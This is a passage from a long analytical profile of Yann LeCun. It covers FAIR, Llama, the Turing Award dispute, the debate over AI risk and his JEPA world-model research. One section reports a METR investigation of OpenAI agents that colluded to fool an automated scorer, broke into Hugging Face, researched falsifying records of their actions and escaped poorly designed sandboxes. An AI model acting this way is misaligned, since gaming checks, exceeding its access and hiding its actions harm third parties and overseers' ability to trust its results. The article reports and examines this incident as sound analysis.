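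Facebook soon used some of FAIR's research in its products. LeCun cited embeddings as an example in Communications of the ACM's *Q&A*. An embedding describes a user, photo or post as a list of numbers, so that software can compare them. Suppose the first number stands for sport and the second for cooking. A user who likes sport has the list (0.9, 0.1), a photo of a football match has (0.8, 0.2) and a recipe has (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.74 for the photo and 0.18 for the recipe, so Facebook would show the user the photo. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, which are set during training.

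LeCun persuaded Facebook to create an Applied Machine Learning group to turn research into tools for product teams, an arrangement he had seen work at AT&T. Demand for its tools was so high that the group drifted away from FAIR, and Facebook later reorganised it to bring it closer to research again.

FAIR's most widely used product was PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks. Facebook released it in 2016, according to techyes' *Meta generative ai models open source* (2023). A programmer assembles a network from ready-made blocks, such as a convolutional layer. Each block contains the rules for computing its output and for passing corrections back, so the software can run backpropagation through any arrangement of blocks. LeCun and Bottou had worked on this principle years earlier, and LeCun says Bottou deserves the credit for it. Other engineers, including Soumith Chintala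 and Adam Paszke, wrote PyTorch.

In 2018 LeCun stopped managing FAIR and became Facebook's chief AI scientist. Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, took charge of the company's AI work. LeCun could now concentrate on his own research, but he was no longer running the laboratory when it began to build large language models.

### Llama and open weights

Some press accounts credit LeCun with overseeing Llama, the large language models (LLMs) developed by Meta (Facebook's parent company, renamed in 2021). An LLM is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. LeCun denied any direct role in a November 2025 post on X, which Blockchain News summarised in *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models*. He wrote that a small FAIR team in Paris had built the first Llama, that Meta's generative AI product group had built Llama 2 to 4, and that his contribution was to argue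 for releasing Llama 2 openly.

LeCun had a motive to distance himself from Llama by then, since he later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 team had "fudged" its published results "a little bit", The Decoder reported. But earlier reporting supports his main points. The New York Times (2023) also traced the first Llama to researchers in Paris, and Goldman names Ahmad Al-Dahle as head of the generative AI group. That group included people from FAIR, though, so the two organisations were not entirely separate.

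The argument over Llama 2 was about open weights, the release of a trained model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. Meta had reason to be cautious after November 2022, when FAIR released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, and withdrew it after three days because it invented research papers and produced dangerous advice. In February 2023 Meta therefore gave the first Llama only to researchers who applied for access, but its weights leaked within weeks.

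Two US senators criticised Meta for enabling fraud and malware, while developers urged the company to open the next version of Llama fully. Meta's leaders debated the release every week. Opponents worried about legal liability and about how to earn money from a free product. Goldman names LeCun and Joelle Pineau, then head of FAIR, as the main supporters of release, and French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* adds Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. Zuckerberg decided in favour, and Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023.

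Meta called Llama 2 open source, but it did not disclose the training data, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. The licence also prohibited some uses, such as running critical infrastructure. The Open Source Initiative therefore rejected Meta's description in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*. "Open weights" is a more accurate term. People had nonetheless downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times by late 2024.

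### The Turing Award and the dispute over credit

On 27 March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave LeCun, Hinton and Bengio the 2018 Turing Award. They shared $1 million, according to NYU Tandon's *Professor Yann LeCun wins A.M. Turing Award*. The ACM honoured them for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks a critical part of computing. From LeCun's work, it singled out convolutional networks, improvements to backpropagation and networks that handle structured data, such as the graphs in the cheque reader.

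Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who led an AI laboratory in Switzerland, objected that the ACM had credited the three with other people's work. In *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* (2021), he pointed to Linnainmaa's work on backpropagation, Fukushima's neocognitron, and deep networks that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had trained in Ukraine in the 1960s. He also argued that his own group deserved credit. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter had published long short-term memory, a network for sequences such as speech, and in 2011 his laboratory had won image recognition contests with convolutional networks on graphics processors. He accused the laureates of repeatedly failing to cite the people who originated their methods.

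The quarrel began before the award. In 2016, LeCun told *The New York Times* that Schmidhuber was obsessed with recognition and claimed credit he did not deserve. In 2020, when Schmidhuber attacked another prize given to Hinton, Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation and that a public debate would only encourage Schmidhuber.

Schmidhuber is right that others had the basic ideas first, but the award was for making those ideas work, and LeCun's group had acknowledged the neocognitron in 1989. His case for his own laboratory is stronger, because long short-term memory and the 2011 contest victories were also engineering breakthroughs that helped to make neural networks useful. The ACM could reasonably have honoured them too.

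### The laureates divide over AI risk

In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, that called for treating the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign it, and he remains the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about that risk.

His oldest argument is that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* in 2019 that evolution gave humans such drives, and that machines would have them only if people built them in. He argues that engineers can build in restraints instead. In 2013 he told Ball that a robot would need a built-in mechanism to recognize that hurting people is bad.

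He also expects there to be enough time to get this right. Park (2026) reports in the Korean-language article *Yann LeCun: AI domination of humanity is science fiction* that he called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul in October 2026. He said that current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, and that progress comes gradually across many fields. He argued that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

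Hinton argues that an AI with almost any goal, even without a built-in desire to dominate, may work out that it needs to stay switched on and gain more control, because both help it succeed. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people. Hinton warns that a smarter one would understand that people did not mean this, but might still take control to get the job done.

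Bengio answered the optimists in a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, arguing that nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI more capable than humans behaves as its developers intend, and that society should prepare because such systems might arrive soon. This lack of a known method is also the main weakness of LeCun's comparison with jets, since engineers know how to test an aircraft and independent authorities check their work. Hinton wants independent evaluators for AI models too, but they would need tests that could reveal a dangerous goal in a system capable of hiding it.

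The three also disagree about open models. LeCun argues that people will get most of their information through AI assistants, and that democracy and culture will suffer if a few companies control them all. In 2026, at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, he compared attempts to restrict open models to the Catholic Church's and the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, and accused companies such as Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal. Bengio accepts that open software has brought great benefits, but points out that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, even if someone later finds a dangerous use for them. LeCun's case is strong for models with limited capacity for harm, but it weakens as models improve, because models, unlike printed books, can carry out instructions.

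In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and called such incidents entirely preventable.

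*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, supports only part of this account. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate through a shared software store that was not designed to keep its users apart. This fits LeCun's complaint about the sandboxes, but METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards as a whole.

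Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together to trick the automated scorer into passing them. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but took part because they thought it would help the group.

The agents therefore did roughly what Hinton had warned about, pursuing a harmful subgoal that no human had given them. Hinton went further and said they had conspired to deceive human researchers. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, but in the cases it examined, their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Better sandboxes might have prevented the break-in, as LeCun says, but the agents would still have been willing to attempt it.

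## World models, the departure from Meta and AMI Labs, 2022–2026

For at least ten years before language models took off, LeCun had tried to make computers predict video. He hoped that a system that learned what happens next in a scene would come to understand that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive Manyika, LeCun says he was surprised that simply predicting what comes next worked so well for text. Video turned out to be much harder. He still considers it the more important problem, and his disagreement with most of the industry begins with that view.

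### The case against relying on LLMs

LeCun accepts that LLMs are useful, but thinks that making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. His argument has four premises:

1. Text contains too little about the physical world. In Paris in July 2026, LeCun said that simply watching the world teaches a child more about it than the largest chatbot can get from the whole internet's text, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.
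2. Predicting every detail fails for data from cameras and other sensors. An LLM can give every possible next word a probability because its vocabulary is finite. The number of possible colour images of just 256×256 pixels has more than 470,000 digits, so no model can list a probability for each. Many details of the next image are also unpredictable because the camera never recorded what causes them.
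3. An intelligent system must plan, which means predicting the results of possible actions and searching for those that lead to a goal. An LLM on its own produces an answer piece by piece, without such a search.
4. Human teaching cannot fill the gaps. Experts can write model answers to common questions, but there are infinitely many others, and a system that seemed brilliant may fail on a simple one that its training did not cover.

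The comparison with a child is the weakest of these arguments. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the amount of raw data is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. Children born blind also learn how objects behave. The point about sensor data is stronger, but a model can draw one plausible next image without listing a probability for every possible image, as video generators do. On planning, LeCun acknowledges that some systems have an LLM produce many candidate answers and a second network choose the best. He calls this a very primitive search and says such systems are no longer pure LLMs.

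### The 2022 proposal

LeCun published his alternative, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. The blog post *[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022) lists the paper's three questions: how machines can learn mostly by observation, how they can reason and plan in ways compatible with training by backpropagation, and how they can represent the world at several levels of detail.

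The centre of the design is a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of actions. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor module proposes actions. The world model predicts where those actions would lead, and a cost module scores the outcome, with higher scores for worse outcomes. The design also includes a short-term memory and a "configurator" that adjusts the other modules to the task. Every module is mathematically smooth, so backpropagation can run through the whole chain, as it did in the cheque reader. Backpropagation can then improve planned actions as well as weights, by calculating how a small change to an action would change the cost.

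LeCun also proposed stacking world models. A lower level would predict the next fraction of a second in some detail, and a higher level would drop most of that detail to predict further ahead. Nobody had built the complete system the paper described, and LeCun's later research has concentrated on one part of it, the world model.

### How a JEPA works

LeCun's design for the world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of missing or future data rather than the data itself.

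1. Training uses two inputs: a picture x of the scene now and a picture y taken a moment later. In between, the gripper moved 3 cm to the right.
2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns x into a list of numbers called its representation. In this example the numbers are the positions of the gripper and the cup in centimetres, (2, 7). A second encoder turns y into (5, 7). Real representations contain many thousands of numbers, and training determines what they mean.
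3. A third network, the predictor, receives the first representation and the action, and predicts the second representation. Early in training it might predict (4, 7).
4. The error is the total difference between the predicted and actual numbers, here 1. Backpropagation adjusts the networks to reduce it.

The error depends only on the representations, so the encoders can leave out the folds of the curtain, which a model that predicts pixels has to account for. LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position and speed of every molecule.

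The networks could also fail in a way called collapse. If the encoders turned every picture into (0, 0), the predictor could always output (0, 0) with zero error, but the representation would contain no information. Energy-based models have to avoid the same failure.

One remedy is to set the second encoder's weights to a slow-moving average of the first's, rather than adjusting them by backpropagation, so that training cannot reduce the error by directly changing the target. Another is SIGReg, a penalty that Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025. It measures how far the representations of a batch of pictures depart from a bell-shaped curve along randomly chosen directions. Identical representations have no spread, so they receive a large penalty.

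A trained JEPA that takes actions into account can plan. The user supplies a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into, say, (7, 7), with the gripper at the cup. From (2, 7), the predictor tries out several moves:

| Move | Predicted representation | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm left | (0, 7) | 7 |
| 1 cm right | (3, 7) | 4 |
| 4 cm right | (6, 7) | 1 |

The planner ranks the last move highest. In practice, it tries hundreds of random moves or sequences of moves, keeps the best, tries similar ones, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the first move of the best plan, then takes a new picture and plans again.

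### V-JEPA 2

LeCun and his colleagues at FAIR tested this method on real robots in 2025. In *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025), they first trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, with no data about actions. They hid parts of each clip, and the network learned to predict the representations of those parts. They then fixed the encoder's weights and trained a predictor of 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its gripper's movements. The video included failed attempts, and the data had no labels for the task or for whether the robot had succeeded.

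They tested the resulting model on robot arms in two laboratories that had not contributed to the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded human control, which they had adapted to the same collection of robot data.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
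| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

A second comparison, with Nvidia's video-generating world model Cosmos, bears more directly on LeCun's argument. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos to the robot data and used it for planning in one of the laboratories. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. V-JEPA 2 did so in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box. This supports LeCun's view that predicting pixels wastes effort, at least for planning. But the team was adapting a rival's model to a use that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried before, and Cosmos was so slow that they could evaluate only a tenth as many options with it.

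V-JEPA 2 also had considerable help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, and tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Its predictions became less accurate further into the future. The results were striking given only 62 hours of robot data, but the system was still far from being able to plan a household chore.

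The encoder was also useful for understanding video. A system built on it watched videos of people cooking and had five guesses to name each person's next action one second in advance. It scored 39.7%, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which used an LLM. The team also combined LeCun's approach with an LLM by connecting the encoder to one, and the result answered questions about videos better than other systems of its size.

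### Leaving Meta

Meanwhile, Meta was committing further to LLMs. It released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the model lagged behind those of OpenAI and Google. LeCun later alleged that Meta had fudged the model's results by using different versions for different tests. Outsiders could not reproduce the results, and Al-Dahle, the head of the generative AI group, attributed the gaps to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

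In June 2025 Meta paid roughly $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox, now reported to Wang (Fortune, 2025). In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation, including some at FAIR, but spared Wang's group, TBD Lab, which develops Meta's most advanced models. Axios reported that Wang defended the cuts in a memo, telling staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision.

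On 11 November the *Financial Times* reported that LeCun planned to leave Meta and was in early talks to raise money for a company. He confirmed his departure on 19 November by most accounts, though *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025) gives the date as 18 November. In a friendly announcement, he wrote that the company would continue research he had pursued with colleagues at FAIR and NYU. He and Meta planned a partnership, although Meta would not invest.

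In an interview with the *Financial Times*, which The Decoder summarised, LeCun said that Zuckerberg had been "really upset" about Llama 4, had lost confidence in everyone involved and had sidelined the generative AI group. He called Wang a fast learner with no research experience, and said of the new reporting line, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." He complained that product teams had passed over FAIR's new ideas in favour of safe and proven ones, and that Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled". He said that staying had become "politically difficult".

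The change in LeCun's reporting line and Meta's turn towards LLMs are documented. His account of people's motives is one side of the story, and he was raising money on the premise that Meta had chosen the wrong technology. Meta also had a reasonable case, because it had fallen behind in an existing market and LeCun himself estimated that his alternative was years away from a product.

### AMI Labs

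The new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is based in Paris. LeCun thinks Silicon Valley is "completely hypnotized" by generative models and says this kind of research has to happen elsewhere. He is executive chairman and says he is too disorganised and too old to be chief executive. That job went to Alexandre LeBrun, founder of Nabla, a French company that makes AI software for doctors. Nabla is AMI Labs' first partner and will get early access to its models. LeBrun remains Nabla's chairman, so he has an interest on both sides of the partnership.

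Michael Rabbat, a senior author on V-JEPA 2, is vice-president of world models. Other researchers include Pascale Fung, who has presented the company's work at conferences, and Balestriero, who is also at Brown University.

In December 2025 AMI Labs' founders were seeking €500 million (about $586 million). They raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Investors valued the company, then less than three months old, at $3.5 billion before the new money, so together they bought about 23% of it. The investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office.

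AMI Labs has published research and code but appears not to have released a product or a large world model by December 2026. In September, Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. The company has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. In his *Financial Times* interview, LeCun had expected early "baby" versions within a year and full-scale systems a few years later.

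LeCun told Manyika that unpublished work is not research, because scientists who keep their results secret can fool themselves. He makes an exception for the engineering details of products. AMI Labs' silence about its plans is therefore consistent with his principles, though it means outsiders can judge only the papers.

### World models since V-JEPA 2

The largest JEPA world model so far comes from FAIR, the laboratory LeCun left. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), five of whom had also co-written V-JEPA 2, trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell so regularly with computation that they could forecast the quality of larger models from smaller ones. Larger models also succeeded more often on real robots. Only those with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping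 an object, while smaller ones often dropped it. The robots could now work from a single picture of the goal. Meta had evidently not abandoned LeCun's approach, and the result removes one doubt about it, namely whether JEPAs would improve with scale as LLMs had.

Planning far ahead remains difficult. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that LeCun co-wrote in 2026, learns its encoder and predictor together and uses SIGReg to prevent collapse. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten simulated tasks, and it reached the goal 50.9% of the time on average. Their own model, which also learns to suggest promising actions instead of starting from random ones, succeeded 93.5% of the time. When they moved the goal to 100 steps away on four of the tasks, success fell to 10.9% for LeWorldModel and 46.2% for theirs. These results come from simulations with models far smaller than RoboJEPA,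 but they suggest that planning requires a good way of choosing which actions to consider as well as a good world model.

### A JEPA for text

In October 2026, LeCun challenged LLMs with a JEPA trained on text. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) examined the idea that models trained separately on text and on images come to represent the world in similar ways. They trained the 109-million-parameter model on descriptions of 940 million web images, but not on the images themselves. It learned to give different descriptions of the same image similar representations, while SIGReg kept it from collapsing.

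To compare the text model with an image encoder, researchers took 1,024 images with captions. For each image-caption pair, they listed the ten most similar images according to the image encoder and the ten most similar captions according to the text model, then counted the matching pairs on the two lists. By chance, the lists would share about 0.1 pairs on average.

| Text model | Parameters | Average overlap out of 10 |
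|---|---|---|
| Text JEPA | 109 million | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.54 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 1.51 |
| Next-word prediction on the same texts | 109 million | 1.11 |

The last row is the fairest comparison because only the training method differs. Balestriero and LeCun explain the gap with a theorem. Under idealised assumptions, JEPAs trained separately on text and images learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if each learns from pairs of observations of the same scene. Next-word prediction pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, and the two share wording and style as well as a subject. The network therefore uses part of its capacity to represent style, which has no counterpart in an image.

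The test measures agreement with an image encoder, not the ability to reason or answer questions, so the result does not show that the text JEPA is better than LLMs overall. An overlap of 1.84 out of 10 is also still low. Software that had seen the images wrote two of the three descriptions of each one, so some visual knowledge reached the text JEPA indirectly. In a smaller experiment, replacing those descriptions with rewordings of the original text cut the overlap from 1.07 to 0.60. The language models in the comparison also date from 2024.

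The theory covers JEPAs that compare two representations directly, but not those with a learned predictor that takes actions into account. This limit matters more for AMI Labs because its world models need such a predictor, so the theorem does not show that they will work.

### The test from mathematics

Meanwhile, systems built on language models had done things that LeCun's argument might seem to rule out. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases, made up a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems and a quarter of the human ones.

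An open problem has no expert answer for a model to learn from, so these results are strong evidence, at least in mathematics, against the premise that such systems fail on questions beyond their training. LeCun replies that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so a system can grade its own attempts and learn from them without human teachers. No program can check in the same way whether a robot's plan for clearing a table will work. Proofs also use a limited set of symbols, whereas data from the physical world are continuous, noisy and incomplete.

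The distinction is sound, and LeCun had described the role of checkable answers before most of these results appeared. But it narrows his case. If search and self-checking can take systems built on LLMs this far, the limits of a "pure" LLM are a poor guide to what the industry can achieve. His remaining claim is about the physical world, and success in mathematics neither proves nor refutes it.

Even if LeCun is right about LLMs, a JEPA may not be the best replacement. World Labs, a company led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, builds world models that generate what they predict. Its *Atlas* (2026) introduced a model that works with text, images, video and 3D scenes. The model can produce up to a minute of high-resolution video as a virtual camera moves through a scene, and can reconstruct a real place from a few photographs. World Labs reports that the model keeps improving with more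 computation. LeCun had said of attempts to predict video by cutting it into word-like pieces, "Frankly, it doesn't work that well." *Atlas* weakens that objection for realistic images.

AMI Labs argues that JEPAs have a structural advantage over generative models. Fung made this case at a machine learning conference in July, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. The Cosmos comparison supports the claim for choosing a robot's next move. But film-makers and game designers need the pixels that a JEPA leaves out, and robots can also learn inside the simulated scenes that generative models produce.
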